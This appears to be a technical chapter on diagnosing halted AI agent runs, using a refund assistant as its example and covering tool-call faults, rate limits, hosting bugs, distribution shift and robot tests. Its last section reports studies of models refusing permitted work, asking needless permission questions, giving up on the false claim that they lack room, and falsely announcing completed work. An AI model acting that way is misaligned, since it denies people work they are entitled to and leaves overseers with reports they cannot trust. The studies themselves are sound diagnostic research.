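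The 12.0% covers only the commands most at risk in one company's Windows set-up. Yang and colleagues have an interest in the problem because they also developed a repair tool that is in commercial use. But they compared what the model sent with what arrived, which is better evidence than a judgment from the trace alone. A refund tool that takes separate fields for the order and the amount avoids the shell. If the shop's harness instead starts a program with a shell command that includes the customer's note, a quotation mark in the note could change the command.

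### Credentials, timeouts and rate limits

A tool can also fail because of a network or account problem. Retrying makes sense if another attempt might succeed and can't do harm. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code applies this to its own requests. It retries after temporary server faults up to ten times, waiting longer each time. If cloud credentials fail to load, it discards its stored copy and tries twice more before asking the user to log in. It doesn't retry when a security certificate is invalid, because a person has to fix that. If a response includes text announcing a tool call but not the call itself, Claude Code prompts the model for the missing call up to two times and then ends the turn.

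A timeout is more difficult because it doesn't show whether the tool did its work. If the refund tool hasn't answered after 30 seconds, the payment system may have failed before it paid the customer or while it was confirming the payment. Trying again could refund the headphones twice. Claude Code faces a similar problem when a connection breaks after the model has finished a tool call but before it has finished the response. It keeps the finished call, runs it and continues from the result, because resending the request could make the same call run twice. The shop can prevent duplicate refunds by giving each refund a unique identifier, if the payment system recognises a repeated identifier and pays only once. Otherwise the harness should check whether the order has already been refunded before it tries again.

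A *rate limit* caps how many requests or how much text a customer can send in a given period. A test with one conversation at a time may never reach the limit, but a batch of refunds running in parallel can exceed it within seconds.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws its figures from the company's customers, who Datadog notes aren't a representative sample of the market. Datadog also sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies worry about such failures.

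| Month in 2026 | Model calls that failed | Share of failures due to rate limits | Rate-limit failures as a share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| March | 2% | almost a third, or about 8.4 million | about 0.6% |

Failures for other reasons fell only from about 2% to 1.4% of calls, so most of the improvement came from fewer rate-limit failures. The figures changed so much within a month that neither is a good guide to other months. Datadog (2026) used the higher February figures when it announced the report in April.

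The data cover failed calls, not halted runs. If each call had an independent 2% chance of failing, a harness that stopped at the first failure would halt in about 55% of 40-call runs. Allowing one retry per call would reduce that to about 1.6%.

Rate-limit errors tend to come in bursts rather than independently, and immediate retries add to the load that caused them. According to Datadog, long agent loops can turn a brief shortage into a lasting failure this way. The shop can reduce the risk by queuing its refunds, waiting longer after each failure and limiting the number of calls per run. It should also check whether another team uses the same account, since an unrelated project can use up a shared limit.

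### What the tool format costs

Even when the software works, a model may solve a problem less often with tools than without them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions that require facts from several passages (HotPotQA), and added sentences that were related to the subject but no help with the answer. They then compared four conditions:

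1. The model reasons in ordinary text, without tools.
2. The prompt uses the tool-calling format, but the model has no tools.
3. The model can call tools, but they return only a placeholder.
4. The tools work.

Each change in accuracy from one condition to the next measures one component, and the three add up to the total difference:

accuracy with tools − accuracy without = format + protocol + execution

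Here are the results for GSM8K, where the only tool was a calculator:

| Model | Without tools | Format | Protocol | Execution | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | 76.6% |

The total loss was 14.1 to 33.4 percentage points on GSM8K but only 0.6 to 2.5 on HotPotQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an error in a calculation carries through to later steps, while a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or from what it learned in training.

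The protocol figures probably exaggerate the loss from making calls, because a calculator that returns a placeholder also leaves the model without a number it needs. A working calculator supplies that number, so adding the protocol and execution figures cancels the placeholder's effect. This leaves a loss of 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of the larger Qwen model's loss therefore came from the format of the prompt.

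The added sentences don't explain the gap either. On what appear to be the original mathematics problems, each model lost between 16 and 40 points, more than its average loss across all versions.

All three models are well behind the current frontier. The two Qwen models have 4 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-mini is a small model whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The task also made tools look less useful than they are in business. The models could solve in ordinary text about 90% to 95% of the problems that they solved with a working calculator but not with a placeholder. A model needs a tool to issue a refund, but the shop could let it check the returns policy in ordinary text and use the strict format only for the refund.

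When the two Qwen models failed on GSM8K, the most common symptom was too few calculator steps. The researchers trained a small program to detect when a model was about to finish too early and ask it for one more step. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out problems from 50.6% to 69.1%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 73.3% to 77.0%.

A model may also choose the right tool and then call it incorrectly. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately. For about 30 days in spring 2026, models traded with play money in live markets and searched a large collection of tools for the information they needed.

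| Model | Finding suitable tools (0 to 1) | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.920 | 99.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.805 | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.736 | 97.8% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest at finding tools but almost always called them correctly. Grok-4.20 was better at finding them, but a third of its calls were invalid. Grok-4.20 still earned the highest return of the models with this set of tools, so the return alone would not have revealed the invalid calls.

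The fix depends on which of the two skills is weak. If the shop's assistant picks the exchange tool when the customer wants a refund, the shop should write clearer tool descriptions or offer fewer tools. If it picks the refund tool but its calls are invalid, the engineer should look at the schema, the template and the parser. As the Kimi K2.6 case shows, a high rate of invalid calls doesn't prove that the model wrote them badly.

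### One model, several hosts

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model such as Kimi, and many companies sell access to the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences between these services, including context windows, safety filters and *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A run may therefore finish on one company's service and halt on another's, even though both advertise the same model.

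Moonshot AI acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd results that users reported to wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. Beyond these cases, the company still found widespread differences between its own service and others. It now publishes tests that hosts and customers can run, including one that checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and whether the calls fit the schema.

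Moonshot AI sells access to its own models, so it has a commercial reason to warn customers about other hosts. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services for a different model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on a combined quality score and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Their slowest responses differed in duration by a factor of 2.9, which could determine whether a harness with a fixed timeout halts. The AIME gap is only about three of the competition's 30 problems, and some gap between the best and worst of 19 services would arise by chance.

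A program that serves a model can end a run because it can't parse or accept the model's tool calls. In a pilot for *Same Error, Different Recovery*, llama.cpp returned a server error for 34 of 85 requests because it couldn't parse the tool calls of Llama-3.1-8B. Two other serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, rejected conversations in which that model had made several calls in one turn. With each program, these faults ended between 120 and 137 runs before the researchers could compare how well the model recovered from errors.

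A model can also behave differently within one company's service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A second fault appeared intermittently, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on.

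### How a developer found Kimi's missing tool calls

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes trying to make a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on vLLM match the results of Moonshot AI's own service. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service returned 1,286 tool calls, all valid. With the same model, vLLM returned 248, of which 218 were valid.

Most of the other responses ended with the code for a finished message. It looked as though the model had decided not to use a tool.

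The developer tested this by bypassing part of vLLM. Normally vLLM receives a conversation and applies the model's template to it. The developer instead applied the template separately and sent the finished text to a simpler interface, which only has the model continue the text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the model could write the calls, and the problem was probably in the text that vLLM had been giving it.

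The prompt sent to Kimi ended after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued with plain text instead of a structured reply. The template adds this marker only if the serving software, vLLM, passes it a certain option. As a security measure, vLLM passes only options that the template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted this option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without reporting an error.

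Two smaller faults remained. When a message in the history was empty, vLLM turned it into a small data structure, which Kimi's template printed in the middle of the conversation. The model also sometimes labelled a call `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`. The parser required a full stop in the label, so it failed and discarded the whole call. According to Moonshot's engineers, a model may copy such labels from older calls in the history. Their own service avoids this problem by correcting the labels before the model receives them.

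After the template repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007), but more than 300 others still failed validation. The developer found that the model sometimes called tools from earlier in the conversation that weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet offer for this purpose. Some of the reliability that customers attributed to Kimi K2 therefore came from the software around it.

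Other faults occur even when no tool call is missing or malformed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made Claude seem forgetful in spring 2026. It began on 26 March with a change meant to make it faster to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn. Claude continued to call tools but no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier calls, so it repeated itself and made odd choices.

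Users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the deletions prevented its servers from reusing stored parts of the conversation. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Automated tests also missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

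An engineer with complete records could have looked for this fault by comparing a request saved before the idle hour with one saved several turns after it. The reasoning would be present in the first and mostly gone from the second. Checking only the model's answers or the tools' results would not have shown the loss.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to take the tool call from the model's raw output at the failed step, run it through an ordinary JSON parser and compare it with the schema. This takes little work if the harness saved the raw output. The harness's record of the call isn't enough, because the serving software's parser may have changed or discarded what the model wrote. If the call is valid but the harness recorded none, that parser is the most likely cause. If the call breaks off partway, the output probably reached its length limit. If the call is complete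 but malformed, the model may have made a mistake, or the template may have given it a damaged conversation.

Next, the engineer can send a request that is known to work, such as a saved refund from last week, through the same host, template and parser as the failed one. If it also fails, the cause is probably in the set-up rather than in the headphone order. Repeating the request a few times will help distinguish a lasting fault from a brief overload. For Kimi K2, EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* has ready-made requests and compares a host's stop reasons and tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. If the shop has no working example, the engineer can use a setting, available in many interfaces, that forces the model to call a tool. Wang and Sang used this setting, where they could, before accepting that a model had made no calls. A forced call may be parsed differently from a voluntary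 one, so a parser fault is still possible after a success.

Calling the refund tool without the model takes more preparation because it requires a test copy of the payment system. The engineer sends the recorded arguments through the harness, with the same account, network and time limit as in the failed run, because a call from the engineer's own computer could miss an expired credential or a blocked connection. If the tool still fails, that failure is enough to explain the halt. If it succeeds, the engineer should compare the arguments that arrived with those the model wrote, and check that the result reaches the next request intact.

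## Inputs unlike those the model was trained and tested on

If no guard blocked the refund, and a saved order from last week still goes through the same tools, the engineer has reason to suspect the order being refunded. Its record may contain something the shop's tests never included, which would make the halt a case of distribution shift.

### What can change between testing and use

Let x stand for everything in a request to the model, and y for the right response. P(x) describes how often each request occurs, and P(y | x) describes which response is right for it. Under *covariate shift*, the requests change but the right response to each one stays the same:

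P_live(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_live(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

Under *concept shift*, the right response to the same request changes:

P_live(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x)

A renamed tool field is an example of covariate shift. The shop changes `order_id` to `purchase_ref` in its refund tool and updates the schema it sends to the model. The request looks different, but the right response is still to fill in the fields the schema lists. A model that still writes `order_id` will cause a schema validation error.

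A revised refund policy can cause concept shift. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 10, but the policy tool still returns the old text. A request to return headphones delivered 12 days ago looks the same as it would have last month, but the correct response is now to decline it. A better model wouldn't help, because nothing in the request reveals the new rule. The shop's old tests wouldn't catch the error, because they would still mark a refund as correct.

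If the shop updates the policy text, the request changes and the right response again follows from it, so the problem becomes covariate shift. The same applies to the renamed field once someone updates the schema. Until then, an unchanged request needs a different call because the payment system expects `purchase_ref`. The engineer should therefore check whether the request contains the new fact before asking why the model didn't use it.

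Even when a model can discover a new rule, it may not follow it consistently. Partway through a task, *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changed which group of tools was correct. When the correct group was new, Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only 34% of its tool use after the change, because it kept using other groups as well. When the original group became correct again, that figure was 97%. Both figures are averages over six repeats.

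### Why conversation can look unaffected

Customers' questions about returns resemble a lot of public text, so the model's training data probably included thousands of similar exchanges. The shop's test conversations are similar too. But the refund tool, the order codes and the procedure for partly used gift vouchers may exist only inside the shop, and a model can do well in a conversational test that includes none of them.

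*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in wording with changes to tools. The study altered 199 tasks that each needed a tool call in 22 ways, most based on faults that users had reported in agent software. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered the score of each of 21 models by less than 5 percentage points on average. Misleading information about the tools lowered scores by about 40 points, and an error message after the first call lowered them by about 30.

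Most of these models were small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the exception, OpenAI's o4-mini, is now old. The larger drops also don't measure unfamiliarity alone, because a misleading tool name makes the task harder for anyone.

A training experiment gives better evidence that unfamiliarity plays a part. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered tasks and compared it with one trained on the clean versions. Both started from the same model, and after training both completed about 64% of clean tasks. With misleading tool information, the model trained on clean tasks lost 45.0 points and the model trained on altered tasks lost 33.1. After error messages, they lost 31.5 and 23.1 points respectively, although the altered tasks had included no such errors. Some of the loss therefore came from what the models had been trained on.

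A private tool can still resemble tools the model was trained on. Many shops have a refund function that takes an order number and an amount, so a model may handle a new one without trouble.

### Altered tools, requests and results

Newer models handle renamed tools well but damaged results much less well. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave seven models tasks with 16 simple tools, then changed one part of the process at a time. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

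| What changed | Examples | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | An internal code replaces a readable name | 91.8% |
| The user's request | Indirect, incomplete or contradictory instructions | 77.3% |
| Feedback while the tool runs | A timeout, or a partial result | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | Missing fields, or several competing values | 45.5% |

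The 6-point loss from altered names and descriptions is much smaller than the 40-point loss in *AgentRobustBench*, where Zhou and colleagues had added a similar but wrong tool with an attractive name, such as one ending in "Fast". Models often chose that tool even when its description listed a higher cost. A plain but unfamiliar name is a smaller problem than a familiar one that misleads. For a shop with two refund tools, the tools' names may matter more than their schemas.

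Some of the altered outputs no longer contained the answer, so failures on them are weak evidence about the model's ability. When Zheng and colleagues removed evidence from a tool's result, the models succeeded only 14.2% of the time. A person who checked 60 of these cases could recover the answer at least partly in 68.3% of them, but in only 35% of the most heavily altered ones.

Two changes can also lower success more together than either does alone. Across five selected pairs of moderate changes, success averaged 44.8% with both changes and 62.1% with only the harder one. A shop that renames its tools and changes its record format in the same release should test the two changes together.

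These experiments count failures of every kind, and in *ToolRobustBench* the models rarely failed to make a call. More often they chose the wrong tool or gave a wrong argument. Error messages are more likely to end a run. In Zhou and colleagues' training experiment, the model trained on clean tasks failed 808 times after an error. It wrote only text in about 380 of these cases (47%), often suggesting to try again later, and made a wrong call in about 428. The model trained on altered tasks wrote only text less often, about 240 times, but made slightly more wrong calls, about 462.

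A model can be right to stop after an error, such as an authorisation error that a person may have to fix. Even for authorisation errors, Zhou and colleagues gave full credit only when the model tried again with the correct tool.

To run such tests on its own assistant, the shop would have to deliberately make its tools return timeouts or records with missing fields. Huo and colleagues note that agent frameworks rarely provide a way to do this, so the engineer may have to write a substitute tool that returns the chosen fault.

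### Instructions spread over several turns

A model can reach a different result when a customer gives the facts over several messages instead of one. For example, she may ask for a refund, then mention that she is keeping one of the two pairs of headphones, then ask for store credit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that average performance fell from 90% to 65% when a simulated user revealed an instruction in pieces. The test covered models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its figures are out of date.

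The loss is smaller in some newer models but hasn't disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with 627 instructions:

| Model | Loss when the instruction arrived in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 points |

Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's when the instructions arrived in pieces. Across the models, the drops were relatively large for function calls and database queries, which are closer to the shop's work than summaries are. Scores on summaries were the most stable.

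The model's own earlier replies can contribute to the loss. If it assumes at turn two that the customer wants a full refund, that assumption stays in the history. Li and colleagues replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". Success on function calls rose by 22.3 points, while success on programming tasks fell by 13.3 points, presumably because some of the deleted replies contained useful work. The average gain was only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss, so deleting the model's replies is useful for diagnosis but not as a general fix.

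Training can recover much more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% of their performance when mathematics problems arrived in pieces, and further training recovered 75% to 100% of that loss. On function calls with divided instructions, it raised success rates from 28–45%, depending on the model, to 66–89%. The models could evidently learn to combine the pieces, so the original loss came partly from gaps in their training. After the further training, the smallest model did worse on instructions given in a single message.

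Models also differ in how well they use old evidence as a conversation develops. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that work with images and text, reports that GPT-5 retained 94.0% of its performance when the state of the conversation changed, compared with 73.9% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The shop can test this explanation by merging the customer's messages into one complete instruction and rerunning the task several times. If the refund then goes through much more often, splitting the instruction across turns contributed to the halt.

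### Longer contexts

Conversations with more turns are usually longer too, so Li and colleagues tested the effect of length separately on 264 conversations. Replacing each earlier reply with a single word raised scores by 6.9 points. Repeating that word to match each reply's original length still raised them by 6.8. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the content of the replies rather than their length.

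Length may still matter in much longer runs. Current models struggle to follow long company policies while using internal tools, which the HANDBOOK.md benchmark tests. The best score listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is 52.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5. But the benchmark doesn't pair each policy with a short version, so the score doesn't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the work.

For a controlled test, the engineer can keep the headphone order fixed and add irrelevant old orders around it until the request is twice as long, then four times, and so on. The request must stay within the context window, because truncation would be a different fault. The engineer can also move the headphone order from the end to the middle while keeping the length the same, since earlier studies found that a model's use of long text depends on where the relevant part is. If the success rate falls only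 after the move, putting the current order last may help more than deleting a few old ones.

### Language models directing robots

Robots encounter inputs that no test set fully covers. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could direct a small wheeled robot through an errand that included finding and delivering butter. The model received photographs and a map, then chose actions such as driving forward or sending a message. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, while people operating the robot through the same tools averaged 95%.

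Three of the six models found the packages every time. None of them passed the test that required them to notice that a user had moved and ask where he was. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 had probably spotted the right bag but turned the robot too far while trying to get a better view. It then wrote "I'm lost!" and abandoned the task.

These models may have scored poorly because they had learned mostly from text and had little experience of steering a robot. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained for reasoning about physical environments, scored only 27%. That result counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Google may have built Gemini ER 1.5 on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the difference between their scores amounts to four successes out of 30.

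All of these models are old, but Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, tested four recent ones on simulated robots. The models scored 86% to 99% for following instructions but only 39% to 47% for handling objects. Four specialised robot models on the same leaderboard scored 63% to 66% for handling objects, though three of the language models followed instructions better than any of the robot models. This is roughly what we would expect if each kind of model did best at what its training had emphasised.

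The researchers then changed one condition at a time in the instruction tasks. The image changes included lost frames, a partly covered lens and visual noise.

| Model | Unchanged tasks | Loss with degraded images | Smallest loss from any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 32 points | 13 points (reworded instruction) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 20 points | 13 points (robot's starting position) |
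| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 77 points | 10 points (camera position) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86% | 26 points | 6 points (robot's starting position) |

Sol lost 77 points on poor images, while Opus 5.5 lost only 20 on the same tasks. Their almost equal scores on clean images did not predict this difference. Some loss would be reasonable for any model because poor images contain less information, but that can't explain why Sol lost so much more.

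A robot's trace can also suggest the wrong cause. All four models failed to stack bowls, mainly because they repeatedly failed to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. The final record would show that they reached the step limit, but raising the limit might only produce more failed grips.

Results from other robot tests vary widely, even for the same model. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three frontier models completed none of 25 simulated test tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 32% of an easier set. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a system using Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve real tasks. Without error recovery, which only that system had, it succeeded in 94 trials, compared with 49 and 30 for two specialised robot models. The tasks and harnesses differed, so neither result predicts how the model would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Epoch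 AI advises against assuming that a robot can handle new objects, places or tasks unless its developers have demonstrated it.

### Comparing failure rates by type of case

To find out whether the inputs have changed, the engineer can divide them into *slices*, groups that share a feature such as the type of request, the record format or the language. The overall success rate is the sum, over all slices, of each slice's share of the cases multiplied by its success rate:

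overall success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

It can fall because the shares w change, because the success rates s change, or both.

Suppose the shop's assistant completed 92% of 1,000 refunds in testing but completes only 78% in use. The shop has recently taken over another retailer, whose orders use an old record format. The table shows two possible explanations:

| | In testing | In use, if only the mix changed | In use, if current-format refunds got worse |
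|---|---|---|---|
| Current format | 864 of 900 (96%) | 528 of 550 (96%) | 724 of 900 (80.4%) |
| Old format | 56 of 100 (56%) | 252 of 450 (56%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| All refunds | 920 of 1,000 (92%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

If only the mix of orders has changed, the assistant is no worse at either type of refund than it was in testing. It always handled the old format poorly, but the test set contained few orders in that format. Converting the old records would probably help more than looking for a recent fault.

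If current-format refunds got worse, the takeover is irrelevant. The engineer should look for something else that changed, such as a tool, a guard, the model version or the returns policy. A smaller group within the slice, perhaps refunds to expired cards, may also have become more common. In that case the mix has changed, but the slices were too broad to show it.

The old format couldn't have caused the whole fall unless the mix of refunds had also changed. Even if every old-format refund had failed, the other 864 would still have succeeded, for an overall success rate of 86.4%.

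Results from small slices can be misleading. If 11 of 20 old-format refunds succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 34% to 74%. Searching many slices also produces false leads. If an engineer compares 40 independent slices with no real differences, and counts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time as a discovery, the chance of at least one false discovery is 87%.

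*FailureScope* (2026) grouped 363 difficult conversations by which of five models failed them. In one group of ten conversations, mostly involving revised instructions and references to much earlier text, DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded every time while the GPT and Claude models failed about 90% of the time. An overall average would hide this difference. But because the method grouped conversations by their results, some groups were bound to show large differences between models. Testing the models on new conversations of the same kind would be fairer.

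### Telling test inputs from live ones

Slices only help if the engineer thinks of the right feature. A *two-sample classifier test* can look for differences without being told what they are:

1. Collect equal numbers of test inputs and live inputs, for example 2,000 of each, and label them accordingly.
2. Train a classifier on three-quarters of them to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining 1,000, again with equal numbers from each source.
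4. If the accuracy is clearly above 50%, find out which features the classifier used.

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. On 1,000 held-out inputs, it would score above about 52.6% only one time in twenty.

In the example with the changed mix, 10% of the test orders and 45% of the live orders have the old format. A classifier that uses only the format would label old-format orders "live" and the others "test". It would be right for 90% of the test orders and 45% of the live ones, an accuracy of 67.5%. This result would give an engineer who hadn't thought of the record format a reason to look at it.

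The classifier may also reach high accuracy by using a difference that has no effect on refunds. If all the test orders date from March and the live ones from October, it can reach 100% from the date alone. The engineer should remove the date, along with any invented customer names and order numbers, and retrain the classifier.

Accuracy near 50% means that this classifier found no difference, perhaps because it was too simple or had too few examples. It can also miss a rare problem. Suppose 2% of live orders have a new format but are otherwise the same. Even a perfect classifier could reach only 51%, although those orders might account for every halt. A direct comparison of halted and completed runs would be more likely to find them.

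The test also cannot detect concept shift, because it uses only the requests, not the correct responses. After the return period changed from 30 days to 10, the requests could look the same, and the test's accuracy would stay at 50%. To find this problem, someone who knows the current policy has to check a sample of recent refunds.

The shop can compare live orders with its own tests and show that an input was missing from those tests. It usually cannot compare orders with the data the provider used to train the model, so it can only guess whether that data included anything similar.

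### Naming the feature that matters

Every live order differs from the test orders in some way, so "distribution shift" doesn't explain a failure unless the engineer names the feature that changed. "The old format stores prices in cents" is a useful explanation because it predicts a specific mistake. The model would read 8900 as whole currency units and request a refund of 8,900.00, which the payment system would reject.

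The engineer can test this by changing only the price in the old record to 89.00 and rerunning the refund. If it now goes through repeatedly, the price format was part of the cause. Putting 8900 into a current-format record should then produce the same halt. If it doesn't, the price probably matters only in combination with something else in the old record, such as a missing currency field.

Zheng and colleagues tried two targeted changes of this kind with GPT-5.4-mini. When they added readable names beside the altered tool names, the model completed all 30 tasks, up from 21. For altered user requests, they told the model to reason more carefully about the tool's arguments, but it still completed 21 of 30. They had traced those failures to the choice of tool, so advice about arguments didn't address the cause.

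Features also tend to occur together. Old-format orders may be older than the rest, and some may be past the return period. A slice analysis would then show many unfinished refunds for the old format even if the assistant read every record correctly. If the refund for a 45-day-old order still doesn't go through after the engineer has converted the record, the assistant may be applying the returns policy.

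## When the model itself stops

If the engineer has ruled out the guards, the pipeline and the order record, the model itself may have stopped the refund. The trace then usually shows an ordinary message with the stop reason `end_turn` and no tool call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that ends a run in four cases: the model calls a completion tool, the model replies with text and no tool call, three consecutive attempts to recover from an error fail, or the run reaches its step limit. Such a harness treats a text reply without a tool call as completion, even if it is a refusal or a question.

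### Refusals learned in training

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the models sometimes decline harmless ones too. A learned refusal appears in the trace as a message such as "I'm unable to issue refunds", without the `refusal` code. Common tests of over-refusal ask a model harmless questions in chat. As *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out, these tests don't measure whether the model will use a tool it has permission to use.

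In some models, earlier refusals make further ones more likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed up to 20 example refusals in the history before an ordinary task. With all 20, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from 0%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 0.8%. Gemma4-4B refused 15.7% even with no refusals in the history. These are small models, but the test is easy to copy by deleting any earlier refusal from the history and replaying the step.

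Tools don't make models more cautious in general. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that handle images and text failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often when they had tools.

It can also be unclear whether the model or a guard refused. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review three harmless sets of code, and it refused all three outright. The researchers attribute the refusals to "security safeguards", which could mean the model's training or a separate filter.

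### Needless requests for confirmation

A run can also end with a question such as "Shall I go ahead with the refund?" *LHAW* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions, counts a question as unnecessary if the task already contains the answer. An engineer can apply the same rule by searching the request for the fact or permission the model asked for.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action such as deleting a file. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models held back in 19% to 29% of cases where at least two of the three human annotators would have acted. They also acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the annotators would have held back. The annotators often disagreed among themselves, so not every difference is an error by the model.

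Those rates come from models judging actions without carrying them out. When the same models had to do the tasks with tools, all of them stopped to ask less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. How often a model chose to act also varied across five equivalent wordings of the question, by 4.2 percentage points for the most consistent model and 52.5 for the least consistent.

Three of the models followed explicit written rules with at least 97% accuracy, so the shop could prevent many needless questions by stating, for example, that the assistant may refund up to 100.00 without asking. The engineer can check a past halt by replaying it with the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action", which resolved 97.5% of simple permission questions in Pochampally's tests. If the refund then goes through, only permission was missing. The question was still reasonable if the shop's rules left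 open whether the assistant could issue the refund without asking, since a refund is hard to reverse.

### Claims of completion

A model can announce work it hasn't done, as in the headphone trace. The sign is a final message that reports an action with no successful result in the trace. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Of the false claims in that study, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

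Smyth and colleagues measured how often this happens on feasible tasks. They asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted easily into one request, and counted a file as read if the model had seen a single line unique to it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the model falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either problem ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs with a false claim, compared with 32.4% in runs that covered every file.

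The researchers designed these tasks to bring out the behaviour and tried them mainly on Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to refunds. They suspect that training rewards a convincing report as readily as finished work, but they didn't test this. The shop can check for the problem without knowing its cause by looking up each announced refund in the payment system.

A model can also complete a task without reporting that it has done so. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving. A harness with a step limit would record a halt even though the work was complete.

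### Wrapping up for lack of room

Some models stop partway through a task and write that they are stopping because the rest won't fit. Researchers call this *context anxiety*. The sign is a message about length or capacity in a run whose token count is well below the limit. If the limit had ended the response, the stop reason would be `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded`.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. This formula gives the minimum length of each solution, and all the solutions fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models sorted the failures into those where the tested model gave up, citing a lack of capacity, and those where it tried and got the answer wrong. Giving up accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of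 DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

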